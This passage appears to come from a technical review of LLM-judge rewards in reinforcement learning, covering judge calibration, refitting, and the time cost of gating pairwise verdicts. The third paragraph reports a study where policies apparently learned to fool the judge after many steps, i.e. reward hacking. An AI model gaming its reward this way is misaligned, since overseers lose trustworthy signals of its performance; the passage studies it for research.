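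Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the shortfall to overconfidence. Correct solutions earned an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, whereas an answer key would give them 1 and 0. But the reward in this experiment also gave wrong solutions partial credit for the steps before their first error. That credit accounts for roughly half of the 0.41, based on the paper's averages, so overconfidence is probably only part of the explanation.

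They propose refitting the two parameters on about a hundred labelled solutions to hard problems, but haven't yet trained a policy this way. In a test on code, refitting on a hundred labels reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. Like temperature scaling, refitting keeps the order of the probabilities, so the judge would still prefer the same solutions within each group. It might therefore improve the policy only slightly but improve a gate much more, because the gate's threshold depends on the probabilities themselves.

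They found no reward hacking. In the main experiment, the judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. Solutions became about a quarter longer, but they lengthened just as much when the reward came from the answer key. On the hard problems, the judge accepted 9% to 10% of wrong solutions throughout training. This is encouraging, but the judge was about 15 times the size of the policy, and training was short. In the experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, scores rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps, probably when the policies learned to fool the judge.

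### Waiting for the slowest verdict

A gate can save most of the compute in a training step but little time, because the next update usually has to wait for the slowest verdict. With pairwise verdicts, an answer's advantage can't be computed until all its comparisons are finished. If each prompt has six pairs and 18.3% of pairs go to a slower judge, independently of one another, about 70% of prompts (1 − 0.817^6) have to wait for at least one slow verdict. Even with 6.6% of pairs escalated, about a third of prompts have to wait.

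Xu and colleagues' batches contain 256 prompts and 1,536 pairs, so some pairs will almost always need the slower judge. If there are enough processors to judge all of these pairs at once, the delay equals the time of the slowest one, and a gate that halves their number may not shorten it at all. For example, if most pairs take ten seconds but one takes a minute, the batch takes a minute whether 50 pairs need the slower judge or 500. The gate is also least likely to filter out the slowest pairs, since uncertain pairs tend to need longer reasoning.

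A gate saves more time when the judge can handle only a limited number of requests. At R1's limit of 200 requests per minute, judging all 1,536 pairs would have taken at least 7.7 minutes per batch, while judging the roughly 276 pairs at the highest setting took at least 1.4 minutes. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold during training to keep requests within the limit. This would make the delay more predictable, but the gate would accept more doubtful verdicts in the batches with the most uncertain pairs.

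Limiting the length of reflections would shorten the slowest cases, but it could cut off reasoning that would have corrected the verdict. The developer can also start judging as soon as all the answers to one prompt are ready, while the policy is still writing answers to others. This would save time even with a judge that writes no text. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge took 146 seconds of each 340-second training step because scoring began only after the policy had finished writing.
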